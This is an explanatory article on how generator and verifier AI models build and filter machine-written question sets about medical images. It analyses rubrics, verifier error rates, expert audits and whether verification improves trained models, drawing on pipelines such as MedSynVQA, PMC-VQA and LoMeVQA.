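# Using a second AI model to check generated questions about medical images

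## What is checked when one model vets another's questions about medical images?

Medical visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about a medical image. A VQA item consists of an image, such as a chest X-ray or a microscope slide, a question about it (the stem), usually a set of options, and a key, the option marked as correct. Developers use these items to train and test AI models that interpret medical images. In many recent collections, one AI model (the generator) writes the items and another (the verifier) selects which to keep, while clinicians often see at most a sample.

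Two machine-written datasets from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write conversations about 60,000 published images from their captions and from article sentences that mention the figure. It describes no check by a second model. *PMC-VQA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write 1,497,808 multiple-choice questions from captions alone. The first filter discarded questions that a text-only model could answer, which left 848,433. The second, a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, kept the 226,946 it judged answerable from an image. Neither filter tests whether the answer marked correct is right, and people checked only a test set of 2,000 items by hand.

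### From a figure or a report to a question

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs*, take their images from open-access medical articles. One figure is captioned "Lumbar transitional vertebrae", and a passage in the article adds that the patient has six lumbar vertebrae, one more than usual, and that the top of the sacrum, the bone below them, is not fully integrated. The generator received the image, caption and passage, and produced a question about which description fits the anomaly in the image. Option A, marked as correct, was "Six lumbar vertebrae with incomplete sacral integration", and option B had five vertebrae with complete fusion. The verifier, a different model, received the same material and the finished item, and passed it. A model that trains on the item gets the image,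 question and options, but not the caption and passage on which the answer was based.

Hospital scans come with a radiologist's report instead of a caption. *LoMeVQA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from chest X-rays of the same patient on different dates. Software extracts the report sentences about one structure, and a language model turns them into a question, under the instruction "Pretend you've seen the images". In one case, the first report described the outline of the heart as "top-normal" and the second described the heart size as normal. The model wrote a question about how the size had changed, with the options Improving, Stable and Worsening, and marked Improving as correct. A language model then checked the item against the report sentences and labelled it "Contradictory", on the grounds that top-normal to normal is no meaningful change. Wu and colleagues dropped the item.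 Neither the writing nor the checking used the X-rays, so the verdict rests entirely on how radiologists had phrased two sentences.

Some generators work from even less information. *MedLVR* (Xi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave its generator only the diagnostic label of a region that an expert had outlined, plus related facts from a medical knowledge graph (a database of linked medical concepts). It withheld the image so that the questions would be based on expert labels and not on a model's own description of the image. However, a fact that is true of a diagnosis in general may not be visible in a particular patient's scan. The method produced 505,554 question-answer pairs. *MedFG-VQA* (Gu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o both the image and its label, and produced 2,059,020 pairs.

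Experts cannot write questions in such numbers. VQA-RAD, a widely used radiology set with expert annotation, has 3,515 questions about 315 images. *S-Chain* (2025), a set with 12,000 medical images, took roughly 2,100 hours of expert work, and a physician needed about five minutes to annotate one slice of a scan.

Checking is quicker, but still too slow for sets this large. In *3D-RAD* (2025), a radiology set of 170,000 question-answer pairs, eight graduate students with medical knowledge each took one and a half to two hours to review 75 pairs. At that pace, one reviewer would need 3,400 to 4,500 hours to check the full set, and more than twenty years of full-time work to check the two million pairs of Gu and colleagues. The students also had the clinical report for each pair, so a radiologist working from the scan alone would presumably need longer.

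Teams check samples of their data. Xi and colleagues had experts audit 1,200 of their half a million pairs. Huang and colleagues audited only 35 items, citing limited clinician time. Gu and colleagues ran even the second-model check on only a random subset, and relied on automatic rules and a comparison with the original image labels for the rest.

### How an item can be wrong

Six faults cover most of what a verifier has to look for. All the examples below come from real generated items.

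| Fault | Example | Found in | Family of check, and what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | Option E reads only "none", as an empty placeholder | Huang and colleagues | Schema: code |
| Stem gives away the answer | The stem describes a grade 1 tumour with tubular formation and mild atypia; the key repeats the description | Huang and colleagues | Grounding: reading |
| Two defensible options | On a coarse dental X-ray, "no dark zone around the implants" and "dark zones, early failure" are both arguable | Huang and colleagues | Answer correctness: seeing the image |
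| Claim without support in the source text | The caption mentions only a view after implant insertion; the key reports early failure | Huang and colleagues | Grounding: reading |
| Finding not visible in the image | An answer about a series of chest X-rays mentions low urine output | Wu and colleagues | Grounding: seeing the image |
| Wrong key | The key names the left anterior descending artery; the caption names the left circumflex | Zhang and colleagues, PMC-VQA | Answer correctness: reading if the text settles it, otherwise seeing the image |

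One item can have several faults, as the dental X-ray does. Faults also appear in items that were not rejected. The urine output and the wrong artery are both in sample items that the two teams printed to illustrate their datasets.

A schema check tests an item's form, including whether it has the required fields, whether the answer letter matches an option, and whether two options are identical. Ordinary code can do this for every item with very little computation, so Gu and colleagues make GPT-4o return its questions in JSON, a structured text format that programs can parse. The rules must fit the design of the question set. Gu and colleagues deliberately give a quarter of their multiple-choice questions four wrong options and no right one, so a rule requiring exactly one correct answer would reject all of those questions.

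An item is grounded if its evidence supports it. That evidence includes both the source text (the caption, article passage or report) and the image. A language model without vision can check whether the text supports a claim, but checking whether the image does requires looking at it. An item can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, PMC-VQA includes the question "How many patients were classified into the middle stage?", which can be answered from a caption but not from any image.

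The problem is subtler in pathology. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, mined most of their new questions from pathology reports. They point out that a report describes the whole specimen, while a slide shows a single section of it. Dead tissue that the report correctly records may therefore not appear on the slide, and reading the report more carefully would not reveal this.

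A question stem that gives away its answer is also a grounding problem, because the question can be answered without the image. A reader can spot this from the text alone.

Answer correctness requires that the key be right and that no other option also be right. If the caption names the artery, comparing that name with the key exposes a wrong key. The dental X-ray's caption doesn't describe the state of the implants, so someone who knows what a failing implant looks like would have to examine the image to decide between the options. But according to Huang and colleagues' own analysis, even the image was too coarse to settle the question.

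Pipelines check questions against the text that accompanies an image wherever they can, which is reasonable because a person who had seen the image usually wrote that text. But this method covers only what that person chose to write down.

### The four outcomes of a verifier's decision

A verifier either keeps an item or rejects it, and the item is either sound or faulty, which makes four outcomes. Wu and colleagues report all four counts. They compared their language model's verdicts with human verdicts on 300 items for each of three tasks. These are the figures for questions on whether a finding had improved, stayed stable or worsened:

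| | People passed the item | People failed the item |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept it | 203 | 9 |
| Model rejected it | 47 | 41 |

Taking the human verdict as the truth, three rates follow from the table:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the verifier keeps: 9 of 50, or 18%. Some papers call it the false positive rate, and others give its complement, the correct rejection rate.
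- The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the verifier throws out: 47 of 250, or 19%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound items kept (81%) and the share of faulty items rejected (82%), here about 82%. A verifier that decided by coin toss would score 50%, and so would one that kept everything.

A poor verifier can still agree with human reviewers on most items when most items are sound. On Wu and colleagues' task of summarizing changes over several X-rays, the model and the reviewers agreed on 279 of 300 items, or 93%, compared with 81% on the classification questions above. But the reviewers had failed only 18 of the summaries, and the model accepted 12 of those, a false acceptance rate of 67%. Its balanced accuracy was 65%. A verifier that accepted every summary would have agreed with the reviewers slightly more often, on 94% of items. Eighteen faulty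 summaries are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely, but the model was clearly too lenient.

The share of faulty items left in the finished set is a separate measure that depends on both how many faulty items the generator produced and how well the verifier caught them. In the classification table, it is 9 of the 212 items kept, or about 4%.

### Judging with and without the correct answer

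Any model that assesses another model's output is a judge, and a verifier is one kind of judge. What a judge can check depends on what it is given. In reference-guided judging, it is given the correct answer. Wu and colleagues use this method to score the models they test. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and returns a score from 0 to 10. In one case, the reference answer said that two chest X-rays showed no change, but the tested model described heart failure that had resolved. The judge gave this answer a 2, and it didn't need the images to do so because it was only comparing two texts.

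In reference-free judging, the model checks an answer without being given the correct one. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers on average.

According to Jin and colleagues, this is hard because checking an answer about a scan takes the same work as answering the question. The common assumption that checking is easier than solving holds for an equation, where one can substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. But to check that a shadow lies in the left lung, the judge has to find the shadow and tell left from right, and it does so after seeing a plausible answer.

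Vetting a new item falls between reference-based and reference-free judging. The verifier has no trusted answer, because the answer key is what it is checking, but the source text can serve as the reference if it settles the question. Wu and colleagues' check works this way. The verifier is told to derive the right option from the report sentences and then compare it with the key. If the sentences don't settle the answer, the verdict is "Uncertain" and the item is discarded. If a pipeline keeps items that the text doesn't settle, its verifier has only the image to judge them by, which is reference-free judging. A verifier's good record at matching keys to reports is therefore not evidence that it can correct a key from the image.

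### In what sense a verifier is stronger

A verifier helps most when it is better able than the generator to detect mistakes. It may be larger, more accurate at the task, trained on medical data, or given more evidence, but these advantages do not always occur together. Neither size nor medical training predicts how three models ranked on Wu and colleagues' three-option questions about change between X-rays. MedGemma, a medically trained model from Google, scored 45.8% in its 27-billion-parameter version and 52.6% in its 4-billion-parameter version, while GPT-5, a general model, scored 47.4%.

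Existing pipelines differ in what advantage the verifier has over the generator. Huang and colleagues' main verifier is smaller than their generator (72 billion parameters against 108 billion) and sees the same evidence, so its advantage, if it has one, is that it is a different model with different weaknesses. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) combines several advantages. MedGemma-27B first revises each item using case information verified by clinicians, and then three general models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V4, must all accept the result.

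Giving a model more evidence can matter far more than switching models. On the hand-checked test questions in PMC-VQA, which have four options each, GPT-4 scored 25.7% when it had only the question, about what guessing would give. It scored 89.3% when it also had the figure's caption. But the answer keys came from those captions, so the higher score shows that one model can recover from a text what another model took from it. The models would agree in the same way if the caption misdescribed the figure or described something outside the frame.

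## What does a verification rubric contain, and what does it throw out?

Developers give a verifier a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good item, and the verifier scores each criterion separately. In 2026, Huang and colleagues presented a pipeline called MedVLSynther and the dataset it produced, MedSynVQA, at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They published their full rubric, its weights, the acceptance threshold and the number of items lost at each stage, so readers can follow the pipeline from start to finish.

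The pipeline started with 23,788 figures. The generator, GLM-4.5V, wrote a five-option question for each figure. The verifier, Qwen2.5-VL, received the finished item along with the images, caption and article text that the generator had seen. It scored the item on a list of criteria, giving a reason of at most twelve words for each score, and the pipeline, not the verifier, calculated the overall verdict from the scores.

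### Seven gates

Seven criteria are pass-or-fail. An item that fails any of them is out, whatever its other qualities.

| Gate | What the item must satisfy | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stem self-contained | The question makes sense without the caption or article, and does not refer to them | Reading |
| Vocabulary constraint | The stem adds no clinical facts, such as age, history or findings, that are absent from the text and not visible in the image | Reading and seeing the image |
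| Diagnosis leak | If the caption names a diagnosis, the stem does not repeat it word for word | Reading |
| Single correct option | Exactly one option is right | Medical knowledge, and often seeing the image |
| Option type consistency | All options are the same kind of thing | Reading |
| Clinical validity | The imaging method, anatomy and disease process are right | Medical knowledge and reading |
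| Image–text consistency | The item matches what the images show | Seeing the image |

Nothing on this list requires the verifier to check whether a question can be answered without the image, even though Huang and colleagues instruct the generator to write questions that require inspecting specific visual features. A question can therefore fit its image and pass while testing only textbook knowledge. *MedSynVQA 13K*, the page on which the team published the dataset, includes an accepted item that defines an angle in the pelvis and asks for its name, so the X-ray isn't needed to answer it.

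### A score that allows no deductions

The verifier also scores each item for quality. For the gates, Huang and colleagues tell it to act as a fair "Referee". For the remaining criteria it becomes a "Critic", which should assume that the item is not excellent and withhold points if it can imagine a slightly better version. The prompt lists six bonus criteria and four penalties. (A distractor is a wrong option.)

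| Criterion | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible distractors | 3 or 4 | Every distractor is a strong near-miss that differs from the key in exactly one respect |
| Parallel options | 3 | Grammar, length and level of detail are uniform |
| Answer-field validity | 3 | The key matches an option, and no option is empty or duplicated |
| JSON schema compliance | 3 | The item has exactly the required fields |
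| Clarity and focus | 2 | The stem asks one unambiguous question |
| Stem concision | 1 or 2 | The stem has at most two sentences and 35 words, and could not be more elegant |
| Forbidden terms | −2 | The stem contains the word "caption" or "context" |
| Multiple keys | −2 | More than one option is reasonably correct |
| Medical inaccuracy | −2 | A statement contradicts the sources |
| Synonym drift | −1 | The stem adds a specific clinical fact found in neither the sources nor the image |

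Each bonus criterion is all or nothing. The verifier has to apply between four and eight of them, so it can apparently skip some of the six or add its own. The score is

$$S = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{bonus points earned} + \text{penalties}}{\text{bonus points available}}\right)$$

where the penalties are negative numbers and "clip" means that a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. Points from the gates do not enter into it. Huang and colleagues keep an item if S is at least 0.967.

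One example is the question about the patient with six lumbar vertebrae, which the verifier accepted. Its options are the key, five fully fused vertebrae, two different anomalies where the lumbar spine meets the thoracic spine, and a normal spine. With all six criteria at full weight, 17 points are available. The question earns 6 points for correct format, 4 for a stem that asks one thing in a single 13-word sentence, and 3 for options that are similar enough in form.

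The distractors are flawed. The stem already states that there is an anomaly, so a normal spine cannot be the answer. The option with five fused vertebrae differs from the key in both the number of vertebrae and the fusion. Applied strictly, the rule gives the distractors no points, so the item scores 13/17, or 0.76, and should have failed. The verifier accepted the item, so it must have either given the distractors full marks or skipped that criterion.

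An item needs a perfect score to pass whenever the six listed criteria are in use. The smallest deduction from 17 is the one-point penalty for synonym drift, which leaves 16/17, or 0.941. Even if the verifier adds two criteria of its own at the maximum weight of 4, losing one point out of 25 leaves 0.96, which is still below the threshold. The weights therefore don't affect whether an item passes, because a slightly clumsy stem gets it rejected just as a second correct answer does.

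### Where the items went

| Stage | Items left | Items lost | Share of the previous stage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures with captions | 23,788 | | |
| Verifier could grade the item | 23,635 | 153 | 0.6% |
| Passed all seven gates | 22,903 | 732 | 3.1% |
| Scored at least 0.967 | 13,087 | 9,816 | 42.9% |

The gates contain the main medical criteria, and they removed 732 items. The score threshold removed 9,816, more than thirteen times as many. Huang and colleagues do not break down the threshold rejections by criterion, so readers cannot tell how many items were rejected for wording and how many for medical penalties.

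Each of the four penalties largely repeats a gate. For example, an item with two correct answers should already have failed at "single correct option", and one with a medical error at "clinical validity". If the verifier is consistent, few items that pass the gates should then incur a penalty. Format errors were probably rare too, since a generator of this size seldom gets a simple schema wrong. Most of the 9,816 items therefore probably lost points on the distractors, the uniformity of the options, or the length and clarity of the stem. Of these criteria, only the distractors require medical knowledge.

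It is also odd that 57% of the items that reached this stage got full marks on every criterion the verifier applied, since it was instructed to withhold points for any imaginable flaw. A model that followed that instruction literally would accept almost nothing. The size of the dataset therefore depends heavily on how strictly Qwen2.5-VL applies the standard of "perfection", and a different model with the same prompt could produce a much larger or smaller one.

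### Three rejected items

One rejected question asks which finding is most consistent with "the severe osteolysis described in the context". Osteolysis is a loss of bone, and the answer marked correct is the complete destruction of part of the hip bone. The verifier rejected the question because its wording refers to the context.

Another item comes from a caption that gives two angles for a patient's trunk, 12.31 degrees to the left in the front view and 16.18 degrees forward in the side view. The question is which measurement represents the flexion in the side view. The options are the two angles, "Anterior flexion", "Left-side flexion" and "Trunk flexion angle". The key, 16.18 degrees, is correct, but anyone who reads the question can discard the three options that aren't measurements. The verifier failed the item for mixing numbers and descriptions.

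One question, about a man with kyphosis (a forward curve) in the neck, asks which imaging method best demonstrates how flexible the curve is. The keyed answer is MRI. According to the caption, the curve measured 51 degrees on an ordinary X-ray and 49 degrees when the patient bent his neck back, a flexibility of 3.9% by the article's calculation. On MRI it measured 21 degrees, or 58.8% flexibility. The generator may have treated the larger percentage as the better demonstration. The verifier failed the item on clinical validity, noting that MRI does not best demonstrate flexibility. Huang and colleagues agree, because the standard method is to compare X-rays taken with the neck bent forward and back.

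That rejection is reasonable, but the verifier based it on general medical knowledge. The prompt limits the verifier to the figure, caption and article text, where the numbers arguably support the answer key. Using outside knowledge helps when that knowledge is right, but it also means that rejections depend on more than the written rules.

### What ordinary code could check

Several of the criteria do not need a model. A schema validator can check JSON compliance and the validity of the answer field, and a short program can search for the forbidden terms and measure the length of the stem. Huang and colleagues put all of these tests in the verifier's prompt, where a model can misjudge them.

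For comparison, the team produced 5,000 items using a simpler prompt modelled on PMC-VQA and no verifier. The first item in *MedSynVQA 5K PMC style* is "What brain region is mentioned in the caption?", which a search for the word "caption" would have removed.

Code would also have caught faults in items that the verifier accepted. Among the 100 items displayed in *MedSynVQA 13K*, one asks which radiographic finding "is characterized by a dense metaphyseal line", and the key is "Dense metaphyseal line". Another asks which structure in an elbow operation is labelled as the pre-contoured olecranon plate, and the key is "Pre-contoured olecranon plate". A program that searches the stem for the key would find both. The rubric misses this fault because the prompt's diagnosis-leak rule covers only diagnoses, and these keys are a radiographic finding and a surgical plate.

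A third accepted item refers to "Figure 1b", a label that means nothing without the article. The longest stem in the dataset has 495 characters and almost certainly exceeds the 35-word limit, since 35 words would have to average 13 letters each to reach that length. The dataset does not include the rubric scores, so it is unclear from the data whether the verifier overlooked the length or skipped the criterion. The 100 displayed items are the first in the file, not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

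A word search misses questions that depend on the article but use none of the listed words. One accepted question asks for the finding that best fits "the treatment described for the distal radius lesion". It depends on the article as much as the rejected question about osteolysis does, but it contains neither "caption" nor "context". A program could also search for "described", but it would then reject some harmless questions. Someone or something has to read the stem to decide whether it depends on missing text.

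Code is also better suited to checking properties of the whole dataset, which a verifier working on one item at a time cannot check. In the 100 displayed items, the answer key repeats the sequence A, B, C, D, E, with a single break near the start. The developers presumably rearranged the options to use each letter equally often, so that a model could not gain by favouring one. The pattern does no harm if the items are shuffled before training, but a program reading the file in order could get nearly every answer right without using the questions.

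### What the experts found

Five board-certified imaging specialists took part in the audit of 35 items. Huang and colleagues drew 15 of these at random from the accepted items, and the specialists judged 14 of them usable as medical multiple-choice questions. The exception was a question about a brain MRI with contrast too poor for the reviewer to evaluate. Fourteen of 15 is 93%, but with so few items, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 68% to nearly 100%. The abstract describes all 13,087 questions as "audited", which can only mean that the verifier checked them.

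"Usable" was also a fairly lenient standard. The reviewers rated each item from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on four scales, one of which was whether the key was medically correct and the only right answer. Three of the 14 usable items got a 2 on that scale. If sound items needed at least a 3 on it, 11 of the 15 would qualify, or 73%, with an interval from 45% to 92%. Two items got the lowest mark for wording. The verifier must have given both full marks for clarity to accept them, unless it skipped that criterion.

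The audit included no unfiltered items for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the verifier improved the dataset. The specialists might have found 14 of 15 unfiltered items usable too. The result is evidence about the quality of the finished dataset, but too little to estimate how many errors remain in it.

The other 20 items had failed at least one gate. For each, the reviewers judged whether the verifier had been right about one failed gate. Clinicians reviewed the seven cases that depended on medical content and agreed with the verifier on all of them. The authors reviewed the remaining 13 and disagreed with the verifier on three, all under the vocabulary constraint. Only four items in the sample had been selected for that constraint, so the verifier was wrong on three of the four. Each time, it flagged a patient's age, sex or history as unsupported although the caption or article mentioned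 it.

One of the printed examples shows that the rule is unclear. The caption describes a six-year-old girl with a hip disorder, and the question is about the X-ray findings "in this six-year-old girl". The verifier failed the item. Huang and colleagues call this a relatively acceptable rejection, because age and sex cannot be verified from the X-ray. But their prompt explicitly allows facts from the caption, so the item should have passed under the written rule. In their explanation, they count only the image as evidence, which is a stricter standard than the one they gave the verifier.

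The agreement on the other gates is encouraging, but the reviewers knew the items had been rejected when they were asked whether they agreed. That makes agreement more likely than if they had judged a mixture of accepted and rejected items without knowing the verdicts.

A larger gap is that all 20 items came from the 732 that failed a gate. Nobody audited the 9,816 that failed on their score, which make up more than 90% of all rejections. Those items might be mostly sound questions with one weak distractor, in which case the threshold is discarding good data and should be lowered. But if they contain many medical faults that the gates missed, the threshold is catching most of the faulty questions. A few dozen expert reviews would help show which is the case.

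### Does verification improve training?

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifier indirectly, by training models on verified and unverified items and comparing their scores on medical image questions. They reused the training method and six test sets from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by several of the same researchers. The student models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

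The method is a form of reinforcement learning in which the student answers each question eight times. An answer that matches the key and is in the required format receives a reward of +1, and any other answer receives −1. Training then makes the higher-reward answers more likely. The key is the only standard of correctness, so a wrong key trains the student to give a wrong answer.

Each student trained on 5,000 items per condition. The table gives the average accuracy over the six test sets, in percent:

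| Training items | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14 | 53.50 |
| PMC-VQA-style prompt, generator saw text only | 54.25 | 54.41 |
| PMC-VQA-style prompt, generator saw text and image | 54.80 | 55.15 |
| Rubric-guided generation, no verifier | 54.72 | 57.33 |
| Rubric-guided generation with verifier | 55.85 | 57.56 |

These figures come from the team's results table. In the prose, Huang and colleagues attribute 54.80 and 55.15 to the text-only version, but that version scored lower.

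Verification added 1.13 points for the 3B student and 0.23 for the 7B student. For both, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on generated items, whether or not they were verified. The comparison understates the difference between good and bad items because the unverified set was not made up of rejects. If it was a random sample of the generator's output, the verifier would have accepted about 55% of it.

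The comparison uses equal numbers of items, so it is a fair test of quality per item. But a developer who has already generated 23,788 items is instead choosing between training on all of them and training on only the 13,087 that pass the filter. Huang and colleagues do not report training on the full unfiltered set.

The 7B student's gain looks fragile when broken down by test set. Its accuracy rose on two of the six sets and fell slightly on the other four, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as extending across the benchmarks. The biggest rise was 2.21 points on VQA-RAD. That test appears to have 272 questions, judging by the increments between scores, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers. Without those six, the student trained on verified items would have had a lower average than the one trained on unverified items.

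The 3B student improved most on SLAKE, another small radiology set, where it answered about 18 more of the 416 questions correctly. Its score fell 1.6 points on PMC-VQA, which has 2,000 test questions.

Each of the six test sets counts equally in the average, so the small ones have a large influence. If the test questions are a sample of all the questions that could have been asked, each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two students is harder to calculate, because both answer the same questions and the team does not report how many answers changed. But chance could easily produce a difference of 0.23 points, and perhaps one of 1.13 points.

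Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, because the data order and the sampled answers vary by chance. The *MedVLThinker* team ran each evaluation three times and found a standard deviation below 0.1 points, but that measures only the variation from retesting one finished model. Huang and colleagues report a single result for each training condition.

The dataset-size experiment gives some idea of how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to quality, since all of its items had passed the same verifier. The 3B student scored 54.87 after training on 2,000 items, 55.85 on 5,000, 55.03 on 10,000 and 55.17 on the full set. Doubling the data from 5,000 to 10,000 items lowered its score by 0.82 points, more than three times the 7B student's gain from verification. The 7B student dipped slightly at 10,000 and did best on the full set, at 58.15. These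 drops are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that more verified data "consistently helps".

Training and test images may also overlap, because MedSynVQA and PMC-VQA both draw on articles in PubMed Central. Huang and colleagues searched for duplicates and report none, but one of their examples is a match that they describe as a size variant from the same source, with a different question. Any overlap would probably affect verified and unverified items alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

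### Which model should check which?

The team also varied the two models. Each row of the table again stands for 5,000 training items and gives the students' average accuracy in percent:

| Generator | Verifier | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V (108B) | None | 54.72 | 57.33 |
| GLM-4.5V (108B) | Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 55.85 | 57.56 |
| GLM-4.5V (108B) | GLM-4.5V (108B) | 54.59 | 58.08 |
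| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | GLM-4.5V (108B) | 53.93 | 56.42 |
| InternVL3.5 (38B) | GLM-4.5V (108B) | 55.20 | 57.78 |

Having GLM-4.5V check its own items, which risks the model accepting its own errors, helped one student and hurt the other compared with the default verifier. The 3B student scored 1.26 points lower than with the default, and slightly lower than with no verifier. The 7B student scored 0.52 points higher than with the default, its best result in the table. Both students trained on the same items, so item quality cannot explain why one gained and the other lost. Either the two students benefit from different kinds of training data or the differences are mostly noise.

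The table gives little support for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that higher-capacity pairs of models produce better data. With the same verifier, InternVL3.5, the smallest generator, led to better results than Qwen2.5-VL for both students, by 1.27 and 1.36 points. The default verifier, which is smaller than GLM-4.5V, did better than GLM-4.5V for one student and worse for the other. The most consistent pattern in the table concerns the choice of generator, with Qwen2.5-VL coming last for both students.

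Training each pairing several times with different random seeds would show which of these gaps are real. The advantage over the untrained students, 2.9 to 6.7 points across all pairings, is much less likely to be due to chance.

Even a reliable gain from verification would be hard to interpret, because students can improve on image questions for reasons unrelated to images. *MedVLThinker* trained the same two students on 16,512 text-only questions from medical exams. Average accuracy on the six image test sets rose by 4.05 points for the 3B student and 1.38 for the 7B student, and the 3B student's score on VQA-RAD rose from 62.01 to 71.08. Much of this improvement may come from practice at reasoning through multiple-choice questions, or just at giving answers in the required format.

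How a student is trained can affect its test score more than whether its training items were verified. Huang and colleagues also trained students on MedSynVQA by supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to imitate reasoning written by GLM-4.5V. The 3B student's score stayed at 49.11, and the 7B student's fell by 1.6 points. A test score after training is therefore a poor measure of how many answer keys are correct.

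## How can a verifier tell whether a question depends on the image?

Developers use the word "grounded" for three different claims about an item, each of which needs its own test: that the source text supports the answer, that the image shows the answer, and that nobody could answer the question without the image.

| Claim | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The source text supports the answer | Compare the item with the caption, article or report | A language model without vision |
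| The image shows the answer | Answer from the image, with the source text hidden | A clinician, or a model that reads such images well |
| The question needs the image | Answer with the image removed or swapped | Any model that can answer the question |

An item can pass one test and fail another. In LoMeVQA, the set of chest X-ray questions by Wu and colleagues, one reference answer describes something as slightly smaller than on an earlier X-ray taken "at 7:48 a.m." The wording comes from a report, and the time of day can't be determined from the appearance of the lungs.

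One question in *OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 450,000 medical image questions, describes a patient whose skin erupted within 48 hours of using a black hair dye that contained paraphenylenediamine. It asks for the best safety advice, and one option is to avoid hair dyes containing paraphenylenediamine. The photograph may well show the rash, but a reader can choose that option without seeing it.

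### Comparing an item with its source text

Wu and colleagues compare each answer with the report sentences, which tests only the first claim. They keep only the consistent items. The table shows the share of items with each verdict and the results for the 300 items per task that people also judged.

| Task | Consistent | Contradictory | Uncertain | Items people failed | Of these, the model passed |
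|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose improving, stable or worsening | 73.8% | 22.1% | 4.1% | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| Describe a change between two X-rays | 90.1% | 6.1% | 3.8% | 29 | 16 (55%) |
| Summarize changes over several X-rays | 94.6% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 18 | 12 (67%) |

Wu and colleagues attribute the low pass rate on the first task to its three options, which make conflicting answers more likely. But a multiple-choice answer is also easier to contradict than a sentence. One item labelled a change from a "top-normal" to a normal heart "Improving" and failed, though a sentence describing the same change would probably have passed. The comparison with people supports this explanation, since the model accepted both descriptions and summaries more readily than people did.

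The team reports agreement as Gwet's AC1, which obscures this. AC1 corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. It rises from 0.71 on the first task to 0.85 and 0.92 on the others, while Cohen's kappa, a more common correction, falls from 0.48 to 0.35 and 0.33 on the same counts. When nearly all items are sound, agreement on the sound ones raises AC1 much more than kappa.

Three clinicians, one junior, one intermediate and one senior, then reviewed candidates for the test set and passed 94% of them on average. The test set has 2,500 items that passed both the automatic filter and the clinicians' review. The other 204,000 or so items went into the training set without clinician review. About 61% of the collection belongs to two further tasks about marked regions, which the team built from existing annotations and fixed templates. The team reports no consistency results for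 those two tasks.

Comparing two texts is easier than reading a scan, even for specialists. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labeled 650 hospital cases twice, once from the written report and once from the X-ray without the patient's history. On four common findings, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 for the reports and from 0.15 to 0.67 for the X-rays.

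### What the report and the image each leave out

The same study shows how much a text check can miss. Across 12 kinds of finding, the radiologists marked 618 findings as present based on the reports, but 245 of these (40%) were absent in the agreed reading of the X-rays. Conversely, 469 of the 794 findings marked as present on the X-rays (59%) counted as absent in the reports.

Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, is the clearest case. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described it (kappa 0.94), but those labels barely matched the labels from the images (0.22). The senior radiologist who settled disagreements explained that doctors writing a report use the patient's history to choose between "consolidation" and the vaguer "opacity". A model answering a VQA item usually sees the image without that history, so an answer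 key of "consolidation" could match the report exactly and still be impossible to determine from the image.

These figures do not mean that 40% of reported findings are wrong, because the image readers often disagreed with each other and the doctors who wrote the reports knew more about the patients. A report may also leave out a finding that is present. *VisualCheXbert* (2021), an earlier study of the same mismatch, notes that researchers usually treat omitted findings as absent. In one of its cases, the "Findings" section of a report mentioned an enlarged heart, but the "Impression", the summary at the end, did not.

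LoMeVQA's reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital collection. Fytas and colleagues labelled 735 X-rays from that collection, treating the two sections of each report separately. Agreement between the sections was low, with an average kappa of 0.31. Wu and colleagues' check uses extracted sentences, so its result can depend on which sentence the software picks.

To test the second claim, a person or a model has to look at the image. For *MMOOC*, a benchmark of over 41,000 questions about everyday images, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models independently whether each image contained enough evidence to answer the question. They kept an item only if all three models gave the same verdict, and people then reviewed every remaining item. Medical datasets of similar size rarely get this human review, because the reviewers would have to be clinicians.

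### Filtering before anyone writes a question

Some of this work can happen earlier, by discarding images and captions that could never support a good question. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues started with about 18 million figures from biomedical articles and ran four kinds of check on the pixels:

- The shorter side must have at least 224 pixels.
- The longer side may be at most three times the shorter, and less than 35% of the outer border may be near-white, which excludes slides and padded figures.
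- The picture must be sharp, with a Laplacian variance (a measure of how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels) of at least 60, and it must not be an enlarged small image.
- It must have no visible compression damage.

About 30,000 figures remained, fewer than 0.2%. The finished training set does not quite match the published limits, because some of its images are nearly six times as long as they are wide.

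GPT-5-mini then judged each figure's accompanying text on four criteria. The text had to give concrete information about that figure, concern a human clinical case, describe what the image shows, and contain enough evidence for a question, an answer and an explanation. Rejected examples include a dolphin caught in fishing gear, a chemical map of a battery particle, and a muscle scan whose text discussed the strength of the scanner. The team reports no separate count for this stage. The resulting 196,000 questions average at least six per figure.

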